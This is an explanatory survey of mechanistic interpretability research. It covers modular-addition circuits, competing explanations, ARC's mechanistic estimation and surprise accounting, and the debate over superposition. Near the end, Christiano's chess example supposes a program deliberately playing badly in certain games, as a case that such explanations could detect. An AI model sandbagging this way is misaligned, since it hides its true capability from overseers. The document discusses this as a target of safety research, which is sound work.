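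Whether clocks and pizzas are the same procedure therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. Hu and colleagues expect that different networks will often share an abstract explanation but differ in the parts that carry out the procedure. The abstract explanation is useful for comparing networks, but it does not explain why a pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, so predicting when a particular network will fail still requires the details.

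Researchers dispute even the details. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, much of the same team, argue that the clock does not occur in networks trained in the usual way. They studied all the neurons of one frequency together. The inputs to these neurons would form a circle, with one point for each answer, if the attention heads had already added the angles, but would fill a disc, as the midpoints between points on a circle do, if the heads had only added the positions. The researchers downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock and found a disc. Its neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of the pizza. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the supposed clocks and pizzas were almost indistinguishable.

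This casts doubt on one step of the 2023 explanation, the multiplication in the attention heads. The rest is better supported, because Nanda and colleagues' interventions tested the key frequencies and the final scores, and the later accounts also end with cosines of a + b − c. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues worked modulo 59, so they did not re-examine the original network. Still, modular addition is probably the most closely studied procedure in any trained network, and researchers were revising a central step almost three years after the first explanation.

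### Many explanations of one network

The clock and pizza algorithms raised the possibility that different networks need different explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a single network can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for a computer to check an enormous number of possible explanations.

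In one search for circuits, researchers deleted every possible selection of a network's parts and tested whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

One neuron can be several logic gates, depending on which activations we count as "on". Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. The neuron alone doesn't determine the right threshold, though we can rule out some choices by looking at the neurons that receive its output.

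The other search started with two candidate procedures. One computes XOR as "A or B, but not both", and the other as "A without B, or B without A", so their intermediate steps differ. Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that could represent those steps. To test a match, they replaced a group's activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They found perfect matches for both procedures, 159 in total.

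Some of the problem may come from the task being so simple, since XOR has only four possible inputs and so offers few chances to rule out an explanation. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but making the network larger increased it. As each layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

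Méloux and colleagues suggest that having many explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control a network. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But explanations that agree on all the tests so far may predict different results from a change that nobody has tried. Choosing the simplest did not single out one explanation in these experiments. The researchers see more promise in stricter criteria, such as those of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple description matches a detailed mechanism.

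### Testing whether two explanations are the same

Some of the competing explanations may be the same explanation in different words. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

Researchers can test whether two networks share a procedure without writing down an explanation of either. They make variants of one network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then compare a variant's activations with those of the original and of the second network. If the variant is as likely to resemble the second network as it is to resemble the original, the two networks probably share a procedure. The test gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means the networks are easy to tell apart.

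Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose procedures they already knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

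They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to supply "Mary". The average was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If such results hold up, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family. But to use the test, they must already know which parts matter for the task, and Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits show that there can be many ways to identify those parts.

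### What experiments can establish

Even a well-defined claim about a network may need many experiments. Researchers often want to know, for example, how few attention heads carry an answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out how many interventions such claims require in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. In each intervention, they replaced the output of the chosen heads with the output those heads produced on a different prompt, and counted it as a success if the model then gave the other prompt's answer.

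The method of He and colleagues keeps testing a claim until the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of accepting a false one below 5 percent. They applied it to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each claim. Measuring success on a fixed batch of prompts was much less reliable. With 100 prompts, that approach had a 38 percent chance of accepting a claim that was false by half a percentage point.

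The number of interventions needed depends on the claim. Researchers can show that some pair of heads is enough by finding one such pair, but to show that no pair is enough, they must rule out all of them, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. Confirming that a set of heads exceeds the required success rate also takes about four times as many interventions when the margin is half as large.

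Equally accurate models can use different mechanisms. Three models from one family could all name countries' capitals with at least 99.9 percent accuracy, but the middle-sized one needed two attention heads and the other two needed three each. The researchers also trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were perfectly accurate, but ten needed two units to carry the running result, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

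Confirming a claim of this kind shows that certain heads can carry the answer, but not what they compute, so it could not establish whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

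## Networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters: what counts as a full explanation

A list of the modular-addition network's roughly 227,000 parameters describes it completely but doesn't explain how it works. Neither does a table of its answers to all 12,769 sums, which is also complete and proves how accurate the network is. The account in terms of rotations does explain how the network works, but it is approximate, and researchers had no agreed rule for how much an explanation may leave out.

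The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes that people have explained a network when they can calculate how well it performs from its parameters, without running it on examples. The closer the calculation comes to the network's actual performance for a given amount of computing, the better the explanation.

### From proofs to estimates

Earlier work on proofs anticipated ARC's standard. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to output the largest of several whole numbers, then wrote several proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain figure. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the trade-off they found. A brute-force proof checks every possible input, so it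 gives the exact accuracy but is very long. Even four numbers from 1 to 64 can be combined in about 17 million ways. At the other extreme is a one-line proof that the accuracy is at least 0 percent, which is true of any network. The proofs in between used facts about how the network worked, and the more of its structure a proof used, the shorter it could be for the same guarantee.

ARC supported this research but does not expect proofs to work for large networks, because a proof has to cover the worst case. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and 100 small side effects in the network can each raise or lower that lead by 0.2 points. In the worst case they all lower it, by 20 points in total, so a proof can't guarantee that the right answer wins. If the side effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 2 points. The right answer then almost always wins,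 but nobody can prove that without first proving that the side effects are unrelated.

Mathematicians expect a tenth of π's digits to be zeros because nobody has found a pattern in them, but no one has proved it. ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning about networks. The researcher assumes that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and makes the best guess on that basis. Unlike a proof, the guess may change if someone finds another connection.

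Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, used this method to estimate the average probability that the network from the compact-proofs study gives to the right answer. By approximating the side effects instead of assuming the worst about them, he got much closer to the true figure than the proofs had.

### Deducing a number instead of sampling it

ARC now calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate. It deduces a network's accuracy from the network's structure. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count the right answers, which shows how often it succeeds but not why. A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses among ten options and nobody has looked at its weights, the estimate is 10 percent.

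ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example that separates sampling from mechanistic estimation. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network outputs 0 on average, but someone runs it on 100 random inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1, because random inputs are usually representative. In a mechanistic estimate, those 100 inputs count as 1 and all the others as 0, because nothing in the known structure connects the tested inputs to the rest. To raise the estimate to 1, someone has to find out why the network keeps producing 1.

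ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an explanation not much longer than the list of parameters, and a method that uses it to estimate the network's average output. If the method gets as much computing time as it takes to run the network on N random inputs, its average squared error should be no larger than that of sampling, which is the variance of the output divided by N.

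As stated, this has a loophole, because the "explanation" could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the method to use a single explanation to answer questions chosen at random from a large family, and that explanation must be too short to list all the answers.

The argument for the conjecture is that a gap large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 binary inputs will output 1 half the time, but it does so 49 percent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Perhaps some gates share inputs, which makes their outputs correlated, and an explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 in 49 percent of the 1,024 possible cases. There is no deeper reason for that figure, but a method that uses only those ten inputs can check every case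 directly.

A mechanistic estimate could do far better than sampling if it had more structure to use. If a disaster requires three unrelated failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, multiplying those chances gives a probability of one in a billion billion. Sampling would take about a billion billion runs to produce the disaster once. ARC's practical interest is in such rare disasters.

### Counting surprise

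An explanation can beat sampling and still be incomplete, so ARC tests for completeness with what it calls surprise accounting. This measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. An event with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly guessing a fair coin toss counts as one bit. An explanation's total is the surprise of the coincidences it relies on plus any surprise that remains once someone has accepted it.

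ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Both the top and bottom halves of the circuit receive all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, which amounts to 256 bits of surprise.

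Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Recording this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and the 256 results now take 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The total falls to about 107 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. In the first layer, each NOT gate in one half corresponds to a plain wire in the other, and in later layers the two halves match. This pattern consists of 15 coincidences, and noticing it alone hardly lowers the total. But wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa, which adds seven more coincidences. By the rules of logic, the bottom half must then always output the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true. The results are no longer surprising at all, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

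Nobody should expect to get below 23, because the circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form and joined the two with an OR. ARC generalises this by defining a network as fully understood when the total surprise of people's explanation is no greater than the amount of selection, in bits, that went into producing the network.

Under this rule, if a network has only memorised a list, and no explanation has less total surprise than the list itself, then the list is a good enough explanation. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a network full of facts about balloons and clowns could have a short explanation, but ARC's definition does not require one.

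### Ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, intended as test cases for full explanations of a network. The best-studied ones find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, so they read the sequence one number at a time. At each step, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the new number and all the neurons' previous activations, and replaces a negative total with zero. After the last number, the network scores each position and picks the position with the highest score.

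The smallest network that ARC analyses reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten weights. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. If we call the neurons A and B, then at each step

new A = new number − old A + old B

new B = −new number + old A − old B

with negative results replaced by zero. The first position's score is A − B, and the second's is B − A. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. After the 3, A is 3 and B is 0. After the 5, A is 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, and B would be −2, so it becomes 0. The scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position. In general, A ends up as the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B as the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

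After a rescaling that does not affect its behaviour, the trained network's weights have the same signs but slightly different sizes. Each neuron subtracts a little less than its own previous activation and adds a little more than the other's. As a result, both neurons can be on at once when the two numbers are close.

We can plot the two numbers as the coordinates of a point on a plane. The plane divides into six wedges that meet at the centre, and within each wedge the difference between the scores is a weighted sum of the two numbers. In four of the wedges only one neuron is on, and the sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. The other two wedges contain the diagonal where the numbers are equal. There the network compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second, so it is always right only if the two multipliers are equal. Training made them equal to within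 about 1 part in 2,048.

The line where the network changes its answer misses the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges. The network is wrong only in the slivers between the lines, which together take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full turn. ARC tests the network on numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction on the plane equally likely, so the error rate should be about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to that. This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

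ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which multiplier is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
| Two near-ties of 1 part in 2,048 | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The four comparisons in the outer wedges follow from the sizes of the weights between neurons, so 36 bits would be enough. ARC thinks the total plausibly matches the selection that training applied, because much of it comes from the near-ties, which the network needed in order to be accurate. ARC therefore considers this network fully understood.

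### Thirty-two parameters

The analysis of the smallest network was mostly brute force, covering the wedges one by one. That would not work for long sequences, because the number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and an explanation that covered them all would soon contain more bits than the weights.

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Even at this size, ARC did not consider a pure brute-force account good enough. Its researchers looked for approximate symmetries, meaning ways of rearranging the network that barely change it. If two regions are near mirror images, analysing one almost settles the other, which saves computing time and bits. The researchers produced two estimates that use different symmetries and different amounts of computing. These roughly match sampling in efficiency, and ARC believes it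 more or less understands the network, though it is less sure than with the first one. The researchers also learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

The third network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC's researchers looked for neurons whose function they could recognise.

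Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of their two old activations. Neuron 4 becomes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. Neurons 6 and 7 depend mainly on this pair. Neuron 6 takes neuron 2's old activation and subtracts the new number, and neuron 7 does the same with the sum of neurons 2 and 4. With weights rounded to whole numbers, the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2 produces these activations:

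| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far, and neuron 2 alone equals the largest of the numbers before the latest one. Neuron 6 is less obvious. In the last row, its activation of 1 plus the latest number, 2, equals 3, which is the largest number in the sequence if we leave out the 5. Since 5 is the largest of all, 3 is the second-largest. Neuron 1 works similarly but leaves out the number two places before the latest.

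A network could find the second-largest of ten numbers if it computed, for each position, the largest of the other nine. ARC's researchers built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maximums and is right 99 percent of the time. But it has 22 neurons and the trained network has 16, so it cannot be a copy of what the trained network does.

ARC gives three reasons why its account of the trained network is incomplete. The researchers explained five neurons that have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are more densely connected. They could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The weights are also only approximately whole numbers, which introduces errors that grow as the analysis moves on to more complicated neurons. Nobody can yet combine this analysis into an estimate of the network's accuracy, so ARC does not count it as explained.

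Sampling is hard to beat here. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, and 10,000 runs typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To compete, a mechanistic estimate has to be equally precise with about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. ARC has offered this as an open challenge. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests testing a method on many versions of the network with random noise added to the weights.

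### Later attempts

Several readers tried to explain the network. One, in the comments on *AlgZoo*, modelled neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 as a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with proportions that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in their activations, but the reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this behaviour.

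Martin Keane replaced every number in the input except the two largest with zero. The network then made no mistakes, and its behaviour was much easier to follow. Keane found that its activations trace a spiral as it reads, so the position along the spiral records how long ago a number arrived. A smaller correction, also roughly a spiral, depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

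Hilton asked whether Keane could turn this argument into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with a way to simplify the network. For given positions of the two largest numbers, the same neurons tend to be on at each step. Once we know which neurons are on, the cut-offs no longer matter, and all the later steps combine into one table of weights. There are 90 such tables, one for each ordered pair of positions.

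This is progress on the mechanism, but it does not produce the number Hilton asked for. The network is always right when the other eight inputs are zero, so its mistakes on ordinary sequences must come from interference by those eight inputs, which Keane's simplified network leaves out.

Paul Christiano announced his return as ARC's executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026). In the comments, he wrote that ARC still could not succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He presumably meant explaining them with a general, automatic method, since Hilton and his colleagues had already explained the smallest one by hand.

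A reader replied claiming to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly, as 0.953019, but the code is private and the evidence is weak. According to the reader's AI-written summary, the calculation agrees with sampling to all six digits. Even a million random samples would typically miss the true accuracy by about 0.0002, so agreement to six digits suggests that both figures came from the same samples. In his 31 August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still called these networks "uninterpreted".

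### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC has had more success with untrained networks, whose weights are still random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with several layers of neurons and no attention heads. They wanted to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them.

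For one neuron, this is easy. Suppose it multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results, and each input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron then replaces negative totals with zero, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 85,000 pairs of inputs for a typical error of 0.01.

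In later layers, the activations no longer follow bell curves exactly, and they are related to one another. Wu and colleagues describe them with cumulants, a series of numbers. The first are the averages, the next are the variances and covariances, and the rest measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Their method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. Using more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

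ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, its method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of neurons per layer. The proof assumes that neurons use a polynomial instead of the usual cut-off, but the method also worked with the cut-off in experiments. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, with errors below 30 percent for some events so rare that a sampler with the same budget would have only about a 1 in 100 chance of seeing one.

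The method does worse as networks get deeper. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve it, and the first full round used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. A contestant who writes as jamesrahenry reports that methods based on formulas alone lost to methods that used cleverly chosen samples. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formulas with the true value and found that the result would still have placed only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, formulas did better in wider networks and worse in deeper ones. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second round closed on 17 October 2026 and used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. These wider, shallower networks should have suited formulas better.

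Training makes the problem much harder. In a random network, the activations stay close to bell curves, so the early terms of the series matter most. Training can make specific later terms important, and there are far too many later terms to track them all. ARC hopes to update an explanation alongside the network at each training step, to record which terms matter. ARC compares explaining a random network to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

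### Is this what "explain" means?

ARC asks for the derivation of a network's accuracy as well as the number itself. An accuracy of 95.3 percent doesn't explain how a network works, just as losing 5 seconds a day doesn't explain how a clock works. The estimate for the 10-parameter network is derived from its weights, as the clock's 5 seconds can be derived from the expansion of its steel rod.

An explanation needs more than a good estimate of a network's accuracy. A network that adds by the clock procedure and one that adds by the pizza procedure can both be perfectly accurate, so a correct estimate would be 100 percent for each. The difference between them appears only in how the estimates are derived, or in the answers to other questions, such as what happens when someone changes a weight. Christiano agrees that an explanation should answer questions that ought to be easy for anyone who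 understood the network, such as which inputs break an assumption its performance depends on.

The standard is also all or nothing, unlike ordinary explanation. The account of neurons 2 and 4 explains what they do and why, even though it doesn't lead to an estimate for the whole network. An explanation that fails ARC's test is incomplete, but most of it could still be right.

A different weakness of the bit count is that it depends on what one expected beforehand. For the 10-parameter network, ARC treated each sign as a coin toss. But swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's behavior, so it doesn't matter which neuron has the positive input weight. The only coincidence in the signs of the two input weights is that they are opposite, which counts as one bit instead of two, so the ten signs should total nine bits. Similarly, counting a near-tie as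 11 bits assumes that all ratios were about equally likely. ARC calls this kind of assumption a reference class. It wants to allow more than one, and accepts that its counts are still partly informal. The amount of selection that training applied is also hard to measure, and for the 10-parameter network ARC judged only that the match was plausible. Comparing an estimate with sampling avoids these problems, which is one reason ARC now relies on it more.

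The most serious objection is that people may be unable to read the result. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language, and to be as incomprehensible as the network and possibly as long. An algorithm would read it and answer questions. ARC contrasts its goal of full, algorithmic understanding with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want, and concedes that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its goal.

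A reader asked Christiano what such an explanation of a chess program would look like. He replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games. It would not teach anyone the rules of chess or produce the sentence "the model is not trying to win". But if the program played badly on purpose in certain games, the predicted chance of winning should drop there, because the explanation would have to include whatever normally makes the program play well.

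People with such an algorithm still could not do what Ylikoski requires, which is to state the principles behind a network's behaviour. But unlike people who can only run the network, they could find out about events too rare to turn up in any test. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model is safe to use, though it would not satisfy someone who wants to know how the model works.

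The plan also depends on finding these explanations. Christiano thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume. But he sees a less than 50 percent chance that finding the explanation of a trained network is not much harder than training it. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the work themselves.

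## The neurons of large language models: can the parts be read?

ARC's researchers worked out what five of the 16 neurons in their 432-parameter network do. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 442,368 neurons. If each one had a function that a person could name, researchers could at least start by listing those functions. For several years, most researchers doubted that many neurons had such a function.

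### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run many texts through the model and collect those that activate the neuron most. These texts often seem unrelated. According to TIME, the same neuron might respond to semicolons in computer code, references to burritos and discussion of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A well-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, where one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

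Anthropic (2023) studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. A rater scored neurons from 0 to 14 for how easy they were to interpret, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The researchers concluded that individual neurons were not "a natural unit for human understanding".

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French". Under superposition, each feature corresponds to a combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to many combinations.

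### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to keep track of three features: whether a text is in French, whether it is about cars and whether it contains computer code. With one neuron per feature, there would be room for only two. But we can also plot the two activations as a point on a plane and give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

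| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. On a French text, the score for French is (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1. The scores for cars and code are both −0.5, which the usual cut-off turns into zero. The other two features work the same way, so two neurons can represent three features without error if only one is present at a time.

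In a French text about cars, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, so French and cars each score 0.5, half of what they should. If all three features are present, the activations cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. If each of the three appears independently in one text in 100, two or more appear together in only about three texts in 10,000.

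A researcher who studied the neurons one at a time would be puzzled to find that the texts with the lowest activations for neuron 1 were car reviews and computer programs, which are unrelated.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how two neurons could represent five concepts, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. This makes the concepts easier to confuse, because "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple", the corner between them. With neighboring corners 72 degrees apart, "apple" would score 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" would score only 0.19 each, even though they are the two concepts present. Anthropic trained a small network to remember 400 features with 30 neurons, and it used this kind of overlap, called superposition.

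In an example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but a network of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million. If language models worked this way, researchers would have to find the combinations before they could read the model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find these combinations. It takes the activations of one layer of the model and tries to output an exact copy of them. In between, the activations pass through a wider layer of units, and training penalises the autoencoder for using too many of them. If x is the list of activations, x̂ is the copy, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the activities of the units, which can't be negative, training lowers

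‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the squared copying error, and λ sets the price of using a unit.

In the example above, the autoencoder would have three units. A text about cars produces activations of −0.5 and 0.87, which the autoencoder can copy by turning on the "cars" unit at 1. It could also copy them by setting "French" to 0.3, "cars" to 1.3 and "code" to 0.3, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. Both copies are exact, but total activity is 1 in the first and 1.9 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty. Researchers then name each unit by looking at which texts turn it on.

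The method worked on Anthropic's 512-neuron model, where one of the features was for "God". Turning on a feature artificially also changed the model's output in predictable ways. But researchers choose how many features an autoencoder looks for, so that number is not a discovery about the model. Anthropic called it a "knob" for the resolution, since a larger set of features gives a finer view of the model.

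Confidence in autoencoders fell partly because their copies of a model's activations are poor. According to Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, when the copy replaces the original activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole procedure requires replacing activations at several layers at once, which can do more damage.

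Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a misleading scale, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than an equal rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this seemed true, though converting loss into computing power was hard, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. In March 2025 his team announced that it would put less work into them, after simple classifiers trained on labelled examples did better at detecting harmful requests.

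Researchers also had less reason to avoid neurons than they had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features and found that they are equally sparse, meaning that a circuit described in neurons needs no more parts than one described in features. Finding the neuron circuit also doesn't require training a second network.

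### The cat-and-car neuron, seven years later

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and the rest of the field misread that evidence.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If he is right, the neuron detects one thing, and it seemed to detect two only because researchers described it in terms of cats and cars.

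The other main evidence was a circuit Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car neuron seemed to feed into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, which he blames on weak tools and on an architecture that made the later layers learn badly. He kept the size and the training images the same but added later improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new network, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

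Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by up to 300-fold. If superposition caused the mixing, the smallest networks should have had the most mixed neurons, because they had the least room. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while the larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in these networks, but they recognise images and are much smaller than a modern language model.

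Earlier evidence from language models was mixed. A study listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, looked for over 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features in superposition, but in the middle layers some features, such as the broader context of a passage, seemed to have dedicated neurons.

According to Cammarata, most neurons that still look mixed start by detecting one thing and come to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might think the things it detects are unrelated.

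### Poles and thresholds

Cammarata's main figure for language models counts "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. The junk-mail neuron described earlier had only one pole, because its cut-off replaced negative totals with zero. A neuron in most recent language models computes two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate. When the gate is far below zero, the activation is close to zero whatever the other sum is. When the gate is open, the neuron multiplies the two sums, so its activation can be positive or negative.

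The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. An activation of −2 therefore adds the opposite of what an activation of 2 adds. Positive and negative activations can have different roles, as in the three-feature example, where neuron 2 goes up for cars and down for code.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. If the same share applied to Qwen3-8B, which has 884,736 poles, about 18,000 to 35,000 of them would still be unexplained.

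Cammarata contrasts the 90 percent with a project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different tests. In 2023, one language model described each neuron in an older model, GPT-2, and then predicted the neuron's activations from the description. A neuron counted as interpretable only if the predictions were good. The newer test measures whether a pole has one main job. A pole also passes more easily than a whole neuron, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes. The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent therefore exaggerates the progress, though tools and models have both improved.

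The 90 percent also depends on which activations count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the Titanic, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. If we ignore activations below half the maximum, the neuron responds to one thing. With a cutoff of a quarter it responds to two, and with a cutoff of a twentieth, three. Researchers must also decide whether closely related sayings in two languages are one thing or two. Cammarata says he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he treats it as a rough guide.

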